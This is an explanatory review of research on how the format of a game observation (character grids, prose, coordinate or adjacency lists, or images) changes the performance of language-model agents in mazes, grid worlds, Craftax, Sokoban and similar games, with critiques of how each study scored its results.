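# How observation format changes the behavior of language-model agents in grid worlds and games

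## How a game state is shown to a language model

Researchers often test language models by having them control a character in a game, choosing its moves one at a time. Many of these games are grid worlds, small boards of square cells on which the character walks around, picks things up and tries to reach a particular square. Researchers have to give the model the board as text or, in some cases, as an image. They can present the same position as a map made of symbols, a few sentences, a list of coordinates or a picture. The form they choose is the observation format, and a model that plays well with one format may play badly with another.

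### The loop between model and game

The game's state, *s*, describes where everything is and what the agent holds. On each turn, software converts the state into an observation, *o*, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text that names an action, such as moving left. The software passes the action to the game, which updates the state according to its rules, and the process repeats.

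How much a state has to contain depends on the game. In the plain grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the layout never changes during play, so the state is just the cell the agent occupies. If the world also has a key that the agent can carry, the state must record where the key is too.

The format is a function *f* that turns the game state *s* into the observation *o* shown to the model, so *o = f(s)*. The experimenter can change *f* without changing the walls, the legal moves or the best move. If the model's behavior changes anyway, that change is format sensitivity. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) build the prompt at each step from a fixed task manual, an encoding of the current observation and the history so far, and a list of the available actions. They vary only the encoding.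 The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so the prompt must contain everything it needs.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, how it receives observations and when a run may stop. The observation format is therefore one of many harness settings that affect play. Memory is another. *Agentick* (Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 grid-world tasks, supplies two standard harnesses that show the model only the current observation. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a collection of six games, kept a history of 16 observations. A comparison isolates the effect of the format only if the rest of the harness stays the same.

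When a model in BALROG names an action that doesn't exist, the software carries out a default action instead, which can be a step north. A log of the game may therefore contain moves the model never chose.

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, parts of words or runs of punctuation. In a map made of symbols, several neighboring cells can end up in a single token. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids this with a text grid in which every cell is exactly one token. The model also receives the tokens as one long sequence, so the board loses its second dimension. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026), which trains models on mazes, lays out each board row by row, one character per token. On a board 21 cells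 wide, the cell directly below another one comes 21 tokens later.

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so the experimenter can send it a picture of the board. The picture can replace the text description or accompany it. In the vision-language format of Paglieri and colleagues, the model gets both an image of the current state and a description in words, so comparing its results with those from the text-only format measures what the picture adds.

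### One room in five formats

The example used throughout is a room with five rows and five columns. Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, so (1,5) is the top right corner. The agent stands at (3,2) holding nothing, a key lies at (1,1), and the goal square is at (1,5). A wall fills the third column from the first row to the third. The agent can step up, down, left or right onto any cell without a wall, and it can pick up the key when it stands on the key's cell. The game ends when the agent reaches the goal square. The key is three steps away, and the goal is seven steps away because the agent has to walk around the lower end of the wall.

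As a character grid with a legend, the state looks like this:

```
K . # . G
. . # . .
. A # . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

A = agent, K = key, G = goal, # = wall, . = floor
Holding: nothing
```

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents mazes to models in much this way, with a number in front of each row and the legend underneath.

The same state in prose:

> You are in a room with five rows and five columns. You stand in the third row from the top and the second column from the left. A wall fills the third column from the top row down to the third row. A key is two steps up and one step left of you. The goal square is two steps up and three steps right of you. All other cells are empty floor. You are holding nothing.

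As a coordinate list, with the row first:

```
room: 5 rows, 5 columns
agent: (3,2)
key: (1,1)
goal: (1,5)
wall: (1,3) (2,3) (3,3)
holding: nothing
```

Some coordinate lists give offsets from the agent instead of fixed positions. The survival game Craftax has a text display of this kind, which *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) prints in full. The display lists each of the 99 cells around the player, and the entry "-2, -2: tree" means that there is a tree two cells to the left and two cells up.

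An adjacency list names every pair of neighboring cells between which the agent can move. The room has 31 such pairs:

```
(1,1)-(1,2)  (1,4)-(1,5)
(2,1)-(2,2)  (2,4)-(2,5)
(3,1)-(3,2)  (3,4)-(3,5)
(4,1)-(4,2)  (4,2)-(4,3)  (4,3)-(4,4)  (4,4)-(4,5)
(5,1)-(5,2)  (5,2)-(5,3)  (5,3)-(5,4)  (5,4)-(5,5)
(1,1)-(2,1)  (1,2)-(2,2)  (1,4)-(2,4)  (1,5)-(2,5)
(2,1)-(3,1)  (2,2)-(3,2)  (2,4)-(3,4)  (2,5)-(3,5)
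(3,1)-(4,1)  (3,2)-(4,2)  (3,4)-(4,4)  (3,5)-(4,5)
(4,1)-(5,1)  (4,2)-(5,2)  (4,3)-(5,3)  (4,4)-(5,4)  (4,5)-(5,5)

agent: (3,2)  key: (1,1)  goal: (1,5)  holding: nothing
```

The wall appears only as missing pairs, such as the one that would join (3,2) to (3,3). This format suits mazes whose walls run between cells instead of filling them, and Li and colleagues use it for theirs. A character grid of such a maze needs extra characters for the walls. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* represents a maze of *n* by *n* cells as a board of 2*n*+1 by 2*n*+1 characters, so a 10×10 maze takes up 441 characters.

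The last format is an image of the room from straight above, divided into 25 equal squares, with three dark squares for the wall. A small figure, a key and a colored goal square appear at their positions, and a strip along the edge shows what the agent holds.

### When two formats hold the same information

Two formats are informationally equivalent when a reader could recover the same state exactly from either one. In terms of *f*, this means that neither format gives two different states the same observation. The five versions of the room are equivalent, since a program could rebuild any of them from any other. The adjacency list meets this standard only because every open cell in the room has an open neighbor. An open cell with walls on all four sides would appear in no pair, so a reader could not distinguish it from a wall.

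The term comes from *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, a 1978 essay by the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. Simon counts two representations as equivalent if "each can be constructed from the other". His definition is slightly looser than the one used here, because two formats that leave out the same detail would satisfy it.

Two representations can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. Simon gives the example of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, which one line cuts into two squares and a diagonal cuts into two triangles. Someone who has only this description must prove from the axioms of geometry that the two lines cross. Someone who has the coordinates of the points can solve a pair of equations, and someone who has a drawing can see the answer. Simon calls such representations informationally but not computationally equivalent.

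Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, add that the effort depends on the reader as well as on what is on the page. For example, they treat Serbian and Croatian as nearly one language in two alphabets, yet readers of one struggle with newspapers in the other. So people finding a map easier than a list of 31 pairs is weak evidence about what a language model will find easy.

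In published benchmarks, different formats often don't even contain the same information. Some information is lost in *f* itself, and some is missing because the game shows the player only part of the state. Craftax, for example, shows only a window of 9 by 11 cells, whatever the format.

A character grid usually has one symbol per cell, so a creature's symbol hides the ground beneath it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that this happens in their own symbol map for Craftax, which also uses the same character for grass and path. Craftax's original text display can name both the creature and the ground, but it lacks the player's absolute position, which comes with the symbol map.

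The dungeon game NetHack has the same problem on a larger scale. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes nearly 6,000 codes for monsters, objects and floor types, which the game's terminal display turns into colored characters. The 128 characters and 16 colors allow at most 2,048 combinations, so some codes must look identical, and even more do if a harness drops the colors.

Images also lose information. Agentick draws its boards at a slant, and its designers say this perspective may hide some tiles.

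A prose description can lose much of the information in a game state, depending on how the benchmark writes it. Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth print one state, an 11×11 room with two keys and two locked doors, in all five of Agentick's formats. The prose version puts the goal "to your right (11 steps)", while the coordinates put it eight cells to the right and three cells down. The prose gives only one direction, adds the two distances together, and mentions no walls. For the 5×5 room, with the agent facing up, a description in this style would report a key ahead at 3 steps and a goal to the right at 5 steps. It would not show that a wall stands in between or that the walk takes seven moves.

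Other benchmarks leave out different details. The description Paglieri and colleagues wrote for the puzzle game Baba Is AI omits the edges of the board. Wong and colleagues give a sample history from the game Messenger that lists a bird as "2 steps away" without giving its direction.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a program to build a map from prose observations. The map starts with only the agent's starting cell. When a line reports a wall some number of steps forward, the program adds a wall at that distance and marks the cells in between as empty. When a line reports an object, the program adds the object at its offset. Any cell that no line has mentioned, and that the agent has not stepped on, stays off the map. These gaps remain even though the program tracks every observation perfectly, so a language model that reads the same lines can fill them only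 by guessing.

*Agentick* lists as a limitation that its five formats share one underlying state but are not informationally equivalent. A score therefore measures how well an agent decides with a particular format, which is useful to know but makes differences between formats hard to interpret. For example, the models in the *Agentick* comparison did worse with prose than with a character grid. They may have misread the prose, forming a wrong belief from an observation that contained the right information, or the prose may have left out something they needed, such as the location of a wall. A comparison between informationally equivalent formats rules out the second explanation.

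This raises the questions of how much a model's behavior depends on *f* when the state and the rules stay fixed, and what an observer can still learn about the agent's goal from its moves when behavior does depend on *f*. In the 5×5 room, a first step up leads toward the key and, because of the wall, away from the goal square. An observer who knows the room would take that step as a sign that the agent is trying to reach the key. But an agent trying to reach the goal square could make the same move if it had overlooked the wall.

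## Character grids, prose and coordinate lists compared

Giving a language model the same game in a different text format often changes its score severalfold, but the best format differs between studies. In mazes, models did better with adjacency lists than with character grids. Character grids beat prose on a broad set of grid-world tasks, and they beat a coordinate list in the survival game Craftax. In a comparison that covered a disk puzzle and a small grid world, prose was the safest choice across models.

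### Adjacency lists and character grids in mazes

Li and colleagues gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, once as an adjacency list and once as a character grid. The start and the goal lay in opposite corners, and the model had to reply with the whole path as a list of coordinates. One version of the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering. With that version, the models solved these percentages of the mazes:

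| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Gemini solved 43 of the 50 smallest mazes from lists and 17 from grids, a far larger difference than chance would produce. GPT-5-mini is the exception, scoring about the same in both formats.

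An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a stored solution, which may be too strict. The maze generator adds loops, so a maze can have several routes to the goal. *SpatialBench*, the study's companion website, describes the task as finding the shortest path, but a maze can have more than one shortest path. Where four open cells form a square, going right and then down takes as many steps as going down and then right, but only one can match the stored solution.

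GPT-5-mini's results suggest that the scoring does reject good answers. In another part of the study, the model read 5×5 mazes as adjacency lists and judged which of two cells was closer by path. It answered all 200 questions correctly, four on each of 50 mazes, yet it solved only 30% of the 5×5 mazes from the same format. A model that compares path lengths without error can presumably find a path, so it probably lost points for another reason, such as picking a different shortest path or writing its answer in an unexpected form.

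A mismatch in coordinates might explain Gemini's gap. Strict scoring doesn't explain it by itself, because it applied to both formats, and Gemini matched the stored path in 86% of the mazes when it read lists. The adjacency-list prompts that Li and colleagues print, which come from the distance questions, put the column before the row. The character grid labels its lines "Row 0", "Row 1" and so on, which could lead the model to put the row first. In the 5×5 room, a reader who swapped the two numbers would look for the goal square, at (1,5), in the bottom left corner. In a maze that runs from (0,0) to (4,4), swapping leaves the start and the goal where they are, so a path with every pair reversed would look sensible but fail the match.

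The grid also needs extra characters for the walls, so cell (0,0) in the list might appear at row 1, column 1 of the grid. Li and colleagues print a short sample grid but not the full grid prompt, so it is unclear how the models were supposed to number the cells.

All four models score between 26% and 34% on 5×5 character grids, which seems odd because their other results differ widely. Gemini's score also stays at 34% whether or not it is told to reason first, although the same instruction raises its adjacency-list score from 8% to 86%. Grids may be about equally hard for all four models to read, or the prompt or scoring may have capped their scores.

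*Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis (Van Noesel, 2026), avoids both the ambiguous scoring and the ambiguous coordinates. Its mazes have no loops, so only one path leads from start to goal, and its coordinates always give the row first. The score is the percentage of the path that the model completes before its first error. Van Noesel tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which doesn't. There were 50 mazes at each of three sizes (3×3, 6×6 and 15×15), and each maze came in 11 versions, nine of them text. With three answer formats and two models, this made 9,900 runs.

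Here too, both models scored highest with an adjacency list, written in JSON (a common format for structured data), at every maze size. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two larger sizes, the character grid had the lowest average of the text formats. These results support the direction of Li and colleagues' main result under cleaner conditions, though the size of their gap remains doubtful.

The thesis also helps rule out the explanation that grids are harder because they are bigger. Van Noesel wrote adjacency lists for the enlarged boards, where walls take up whole cells, and these lists still beat the character grids. The JSON lists used the most input tokens of any format, contrary to the thesis's hypothesis that compact formats would do better.

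Adjacency lists may help because they show which neighbors of each cell are open, and a systematic search needs that information at every cell it visits. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, visits every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. In the 5×5 room, the agent's cell (3,2) appears in three pairs of the adjacency list, and those pairs give the three possible moves. With the character grid, the solver has to find the characters directly above and below the agent, which are several tokens away, and check that they aren't walls.

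Van Noesel searched Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning for words such as "queue" and "visited", which suggest that the model is carrying out a breadth-first search. The model scored higher with formats for which its reasoning included more of these words. The words appeared in fewer than 20% of its answers for character grids. This is suggestive, but van Noesel took the first word list from reasoning about adjacency lists, so the count may miss searches that the model describes differently when it reads a grid. Li and colleagues also observed Gemini-2.5-Flash writing out breadth-first searches when it answered distance questions from adjacency lists.

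### Character grids against prose and coordinates

Most game benchmarks compare character grids with prose or with lists of objects and positions, and don't include adjacency lists. Agents usually perform better with the character grid.

In Agentick, Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth tested small open models from the Qwen family on character grids and on prose. Each condition had 3,700 episodes, with 25 at each of four difficulty levels for each of 37 tasks. Scores are scaled so that an agent moving at random gets 0 and a program written to solve the task gets 1. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 on character grids and 0.181 on prose.

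The difference is modest, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher score, 0.16 to 0.29, includes the lower score. Because the two conditions used the same episodes, comparing them episode by episode would be a more sensitive test. The other Qwen models also did better with character grids, but some of the difference may arise because Agentick's prose omits information, such as the walls.

Letting the model reason before acting made a much larger difference than changing the format. On character grids, Qwen3.5-4B scored only 0.023 when it had to name an action at once, a tenth of what it scored after writing a few sentences first. Training also raised the score. Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth trained the same model on 250,000 examples, each pairing a character grid with the action that the solving program took. Afterward it scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it. So a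 model that at first needs to reason about a character grid can learn to act on one directly, which suggests that a format is difficult partly because the model lacks practice with it.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared formats with stronger models in GlyphBench, a later collection of text-based games. They used Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through nine floors. Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) played from a character grid, from the game's original text display of cell offsets and from images. All three earned the most reward with the character grid. Sol averaged 11.4% of the 226-point maximum with the grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the original text.

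Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the grid saves the model from rebuilding a map from coordinates or recognizing objects in an image. This is plausible, but each average comes from only five episodes, and the formats differ in content. The grid did better than the original text even though it gives less detail about the ground.

But only the grid came with the player's absolute row and column. This could matter a great deal because the harness had the model save landmarks for later, and the sample entry in its instructions records a lake by row and column. A player given its position as row 24, column 24 can save a tree two cells up and two cells left as row 22, column 22, and return to it later. A player given only offsets has to count its own moves, because every object's offset changes with each step. Some of the grid's advantage may therefore come from the line of status text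 that gives the player's position. Adding that line to the original text display would show how much.

GlyphBench also reports a wider comparison, in which Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested five models on four BALROG games after replacing the original text with character grids. Three of the games, BabyAI, Baba Is AI and Crafter, originally describe objects by their distance or offset. The fourth, the dungeon game MiniHack, already includes a character map along with descriptions. Of the 20 average scores, 12 rose, five stayed the same and three fell. If the format made no difference and each of the 15 changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the same models and games recur and the changes therefore aren't independent.

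All five models improved on Crafter. The largest gain was on MiniHack, where GPT-6 Astra rose from 65% to 85%, even though the original version already included a map. So recent models are still sensitive to format, and the details of a map can matter as much as having one.

### Prose against symbolic encodings

Wong and colleagues instead found prose to be the most robust format, meaning that it was rarely a bad choice for any model. They tested seven open models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

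One of their two tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves three disks of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The starting position looks like this in three of their formats:

```
Prose:       Peg A has disks 2, 1 and 0. Pegs B and C are empty.
Dictionary:  {"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []}
Matrix:      [[2,1,0], [-1,-1,-1], [-1,-1,-1]]
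```

The largest model, Llama3.3-70B, scored 0.67 with prose, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix, on a scale where 1 means solving the puzzle. All three formats describe the position completely, so missing information can't explain the differences.

The matrix fills empty places with −1, and Wong and colleagues saw models treat this as a disk. A disk numbered −1 would be smaller than every real disk, so moving any disk to an empty peg would seem illegal, even on the first move of the game. The dictionary shows an empty peg as an empty pair of brackets, and the more successful models used this to rule out illegal moves. LLaVA-7B, a smaller model, instead repeatedly tried to take disks from empty pegs.

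Averaged over the seven models, Tower of Hanoi scores are 0.31 for prose, 0.26 for a tagged list that mixes words and symbols, 0.25 for the dictionary and 0.21 for the matrix. But prose's lead depends on Llama3.3-70B, and without that model prose and the dictionary both average 0.25. DeepSeek-R1-14B did best with the dictionary, scoring 0.45 against 0.33 for prose. Wong and colleagues think that models trained more on code and structured data handle formats like the dictionary better.

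These averages come from ten runs per model and format, but only five for Llama3.3-70B. That model scored 0.48 with the tagged list in this comparison. In the same researchers' separate experiment on how much history to show, it scored 0.66 with the tagged list and the full history, and 1.00 with the same list and a summary. Differences of 0.2 between formats are therefore hard to interpret for this model. Its drop from 0.67 to 0.22 is larger, and the scores with the matrix varied little between runs.

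The other task was Messenger, a grid world in which the agent must pick up a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The game's manual explains which object plays which role, but it uses synonyms, so the model has to work out that a "wizard" in one place is the "mage" in another. The models averaged 0.45 with prose and 0.37 with a fully symbolic format. With symbols, they often failed to recognize which object was the enemy, the message or the goal.

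Models averaged 0.41 on a version of Messenger with coordinates. They had trouble with direction and often moved away from their target. To go from (3,2) to the key at (1,1) in the 5×5 room, a model has to subtract the row numbers and account for smaller rows being higher up. Adding only the agent's own coordinates to the prose raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.75, but the score of LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, the smallest model, fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

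### Maps that the model draws itself

Wong and colleagues also had models draw a character map from the text before choosing an action, a method called Visualization-of-Thought. On a BabyAI task where the agent must find and pick up an object, Qwen2.5VL-7B succeeded in 6 of 25 runs with text alone and in 17 of 25 when it drew its own map. When the researchers gave it a perfect map, which a program generated from the true state, it succeeded in only 4.

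The researchers conclude that drawing the map helps because it makes the model work out where things are, one object at a time. They also suggest that the program's map may have used a layout or symbols unfamiliar to the model, while the model's own map followed conventions it knew. A third possibility is that writing anything relevant before acting would have helped. The experiment had no condition in which the model wrote an equally long description without a map, or copied out the perfect map before acting. Either would help separate these explanations.

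Drawing maps doesn't always help. On a simpler BabyAI task, walking to an object, the same model's score fell from 0.96 to 0.60 when it drew maps. Smaller models often drew wrong maps. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, for example, drew the three disks of the Tower of Hanoi as a table with the numbers 0 to 8. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B benefited much more and reached a perfect score on three BabyAI tasks, up from 0.10 on one of them.

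### Changing only the notation

The cleanest test of a format would change only the symbols. In the 5×5 room, the experimenter could write Q for the key and W for the walls, and update the legend to match. If a model then played worse, either it had relied on familiar meanings, such as # for a wall, or the new characters became less convenient tokens. The test could also show whether unfamiliar symbols were the problem with the perfect map in BabyAI.

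None of these studies ran that test for a grid. GlyphBench's MiniHack comparison comes close, because both versions contain a map, but the original version also has descriptions in words. Van Noesel's two kinds of adjacency list are a better match. Both give the same connections, one in plain text with markers and the other in JSON, and both Gemini models did better with JSON. So notation alone can affect the score even when the model doesn't have to read a two-dimensional layout.

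### Why the rankings conflict

The tasks differ between studies. To solve a maze, a model mainly needs to know which cells connect, and an adjacency list gives this directly. In Li and colleagues' study, the model is expected to answer with a list of cells, which it can copy from the input. In a game such as Craftax or Messenger, the model must answer with a direction or another action, so it also has to turn positions into directions.

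Van Noesel's comparison of three answer formats shows that this extra step hurts performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did noticeably worse when it gave the path as up, down, left and right instead of as coordinates, and it scored close to zero when it gave turns relative to the direction it was facing. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled up, down, left and right almost as well as coordinates. Adjacency lists remained the best input for both models, so the match between input and answer can't be the whole reason for their success. But nobody has shown that they would also work best in a game where objects move and have roles.

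The Craftax and maze results conflict most directly on lists that describe every cell. In van Noesel's maze experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with such a list than with a character grid, while in Craftax the character grid did much better. The maze list gives fixed coordinates for a fixed layout, and the model reads it once. In Craftax, the model gets a new list every turn, and all the offsets shift whenever the player moves. A format that works for a single puzzle may therefore make it hard to remember a world over hundreds of turns.

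The amount of reasoning can reverse the ranking of formats even for one model on one task. Without the instruction to reason first, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 34% of Li and colleagues' 5×5 mazes from character grids and only 8% from adjacency lists. With the instruction, it solved 34% from grids and 86% from lists. The doubts about the scoring apply here too, but a reversal makes sense if a list is useful mainly for step-by-step search, which a model can't carry out when it has to answer at once.

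Models also differ in which formats they handle well. The dictionary format that helped DeepSeek-R1-14B on the Tower of Hanoi more than halved the score of Llama3.3-70B, a model five times as large. A ranking of formats based on one model may therefore not hold for another, and larger models aren't always less sensitive to format. The result for prose may also not apply to stronger models. Wong and colleagues tested open models that are now well behind the best, while GlyphBench tested much stronger ones with a large reasoning budget and found an advantage for grids.

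Prose observations also differ in how much information they contain. On the Tower of Hanoi, two short sentences give the complete position, while Agentick's prose can omit the walls. If models do well with prose in the first case and badly in the second, the missing information could explain the difference, even if they read prose equally well in both.

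## Images compared with text

Language models usually play a grid game better from text than from a picture of the same board, as long as the text keeps the layout clear. This was true of most models in 2024, when they played badly from pictures, and it was still true in September 2026, even though the best models by then played well from pictures. Pictures work better when a task depends on recognizing shapes.

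### The first comparisons

When Paglieri and colleagues added images to the text descriptions in BALROG, several models scored lower than with the text alone. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
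| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The text and image columns probably cover different games. One of the six games, TextWorld, has no images, and both Gemini models scored zero on it because Google's interface flagged the prompts as unsafe. If the image column averages only the other five games, Gemini 1.5 Pro's matching text score is 21.0 × 6/5, or 25.2, almost the same as its score with images. The same correction turns Gemini 1.5 Flash's small gain with images into a loss, from 17.6 with text to 14.9 with images. GPT-4o's drop is harder to explain this way, because its TextWorld score would have to be about 81, two and a half times its text average.

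Paglieri and colleagues suggest that many vision-language models learn mainly from captioned natural photographs, which look nothing like a game board. They think Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better partly because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers from screenshots.

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) used images in place of text. The prompts didn't explain the rules, so the models had to work out each game from an expert player's demonstrations, which ranged in number from none to 512 complete games.

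In the easiest task, the player had to walk to a target on a 10×10 grid with no obstacles. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was nearly perfect when given a character grid or the coordinates of the player and target. GPT-4o and o1 both did well with images, so some models could already navigate a simple grid from images in 2024. The two Gemini 1.5 models improved steadily as they saw more demonstrations with coordinates or images, but with character grids, most models got worse as the number of demonstrations increased.

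Tic-tac-toe gave a different result. With a character grid, o1 matched the expert against an opponent that moved at random. With images, it struggled to do better than random play, although the board has only nine cells.

For chess, Ruoss and colleagues compared an image with three kinds of text. After White opens by moving a pawn two squares forward, the text versions look roughly like this:

```
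Character grid:
r n b q k b n r
p p p p p p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . . . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B N R

FEN:  rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1

PGN:  1. e4
```

FEN is a standard notation that writes the board row by row and uses digits to count empty squares. PGN lists the moves played so far, so the player has to reconstruct the board from them. PGN still gave the best results, especially for GPT-4o, though even GPT-4o lost most of its games to a deliberately weakened chess program. The models had probably seen many lists of moves in training, because books and websites record chess games that way, and a familiar format may be easier to use than one that shows where the pieces are.

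Images also take up more of the prompt than text. The same model might have room for 256 demonstrations as character grids but only 16 as images. This limit probably had little effect on the chess results, because extra demonstrations hardly helped in any format.

### The same puzzles as pictures and as characters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 17 visual tasks for *VisGym* and redrew four of them in ASCII characters. In Maze 2D, the model moves through a maze to a red square. In Sliding Block, it slides blocks into a target arrangement, and in Patch Reassembly, it fits pieces together to fill a grid. In Matchstick Equation, it moves matchsticks to correct a false equation. In both versions, the model makes one move at a time and receives short messages, such as a warning that it can't move into a wall.

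GPT-5 did substantially better with text than with images on most of the four puzzles, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on one and changed little on two. The puzzle on which it got worse must be Matchstick Equation, because every model did substantially better with images there.

The open models Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V did poorly in both formats. Several of these puzzles are hard in any case. Across all the models that Wang and colleagues tested with images, the average success rate was around 1% on Patch Reassembly and below 5% on Sliding Block, so most attempts would still fail even if those rates tripled.

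Matchstick Equation came out differently because of how its text version draws the numbers. It uses large numerals built out of smaller characters, in the style of a program called figlet. In that style, a 3 and a 5 look like this:

```
 _____     ____
|___ /    | ___|
  |_ \    |___ \
 ___) |    ___) |
|____/    |____/
```

The two numerals have the same last two lines, so the model must combine characters from several lines to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues blame the irregular shapes and spacing of these characters. This text is a picture made of punctuation, whereas each symbol in a character grid stands for something on the board. A list of the matchsticks in each numeral might work much better, so the result doesn't show that text is a bad format for matchstick puzzles.

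The models may not have seen the matchstick pictures clearly either. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting and solved pictures and asked whether they looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes 57% of the time for Matchstick Equation, where the solution can differ from the start by a single moved matchstick.

Text also changed how the models failed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the failures in recorded games. Except in Matchstick Equation, models given text were much less likely to get stuck repeating the same action. In another experiment, the researchers removed the written messages about illegal moves from four of the image tasks, and every model's average performance fell. Without those messages, the gap between images and text might therefore have been larger.

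### Screenshots and text with newer models

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang et al., September 2026) compared the two formats with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In its setup, a planner looks at the board and sets a short-term goal, such as fetching a key, and an actor chooses the moves. The same model can fill both roles.

The agents played 200 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and 150 levels of MiniGrid, a set of small rooms with keys, doors and other objects. They attempted each level eight times, using either screenshots or text. The Sokoban text was a grid of characters, while the MiniGrid text described the visible objects, the state of each door and the direction the agent was facing.

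Both roles also had to report certain facts about the board. In Sokoban, they counted the boxes, the targets and the boxes already on targets, and named what was in each of the four cells around the player. In MiniGrid, they counted the keys on the board and the locked, closed and open doors, and named what was directly ahead. The researchers compared the two reports whenever the actor took over from the planner on an unchanged board, before either role had seen the other's report. They calculated two measures from these handoffs:

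- **State correctness** is the share of handoffs at which a role's report is right in every field.
- **State mismatch** is the share of handoffs at which the planner's and actor's reports differ in at least one field.

Suppose the agent in the 5×5 room faces up. A correct MiniGrid report would list one key, no doors and an empty cell ahead. If the planner reports this but the actor reports a wall ahead, the handoff counts as a mismatch and the actor's report counts as incorrect. If both report a wall, there is no mismatch, but both reports are incorrect.

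State correctness is a strict measure because all five MiniGrid fields must be right. A model that gets each field right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct report only 77% of the time.

These are the results, in percent, for pairs in which one model filled both roles:

| Model | Success, image | Success, text | Planner correct, image | Planner correct, text | Mismatch, image | Mismatch, text |
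|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 95.9 | 88.2 | 98.4 | 26.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 98.7 | 41.6 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.9 | 63.6 | 28.4 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 20.8 | 14.9 | 26.9 | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 83.6 | 92.2 |

The study covers 16 pairings, including pairs of different models. Text raised the success rate in 13 of them and changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points in the other three. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded almost five times as often with text. Opus 5 already did well with screenshots, but text cut its failure rate from 13.7% to 4.1%.

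GPT-5.6 Sol's planner wrote almost perfect reports when it was given text. With screenshots, barely half of its reports were fully correct, yet the model still succeeded in 71.8% of its attempts. Some of the errors must have been harmless, since miscounting boxes on the far side of the board, for example, needn't change the next move.

Kimi K3's success rate nearly doubled with text, while its planner's correctness hardly changed. The Sokoban report leaves out the positions of distant boxes and the layout of the walls, so text may have helped Kimi K3 with facts that the researchers didn't measure.

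The reports may also favor text because keys are probably easier to count in a written description that names each one than in a picture. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the reports that text helps agents play the game.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested how stable the readings were by asking each role for eight reports on each of 300 boards, using the same prompt. When Opus 5 acted as planner, two of its reports on the same screenshot differed 25.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% for text. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 35.4% with screenshots to 6.4% with text. So if either model misreads a screenshot, it may read it differently on another try. Qwen3-VL-8B was less consistent with text when it acted as planner, and its rate rose from 61.8% to 81.8%.

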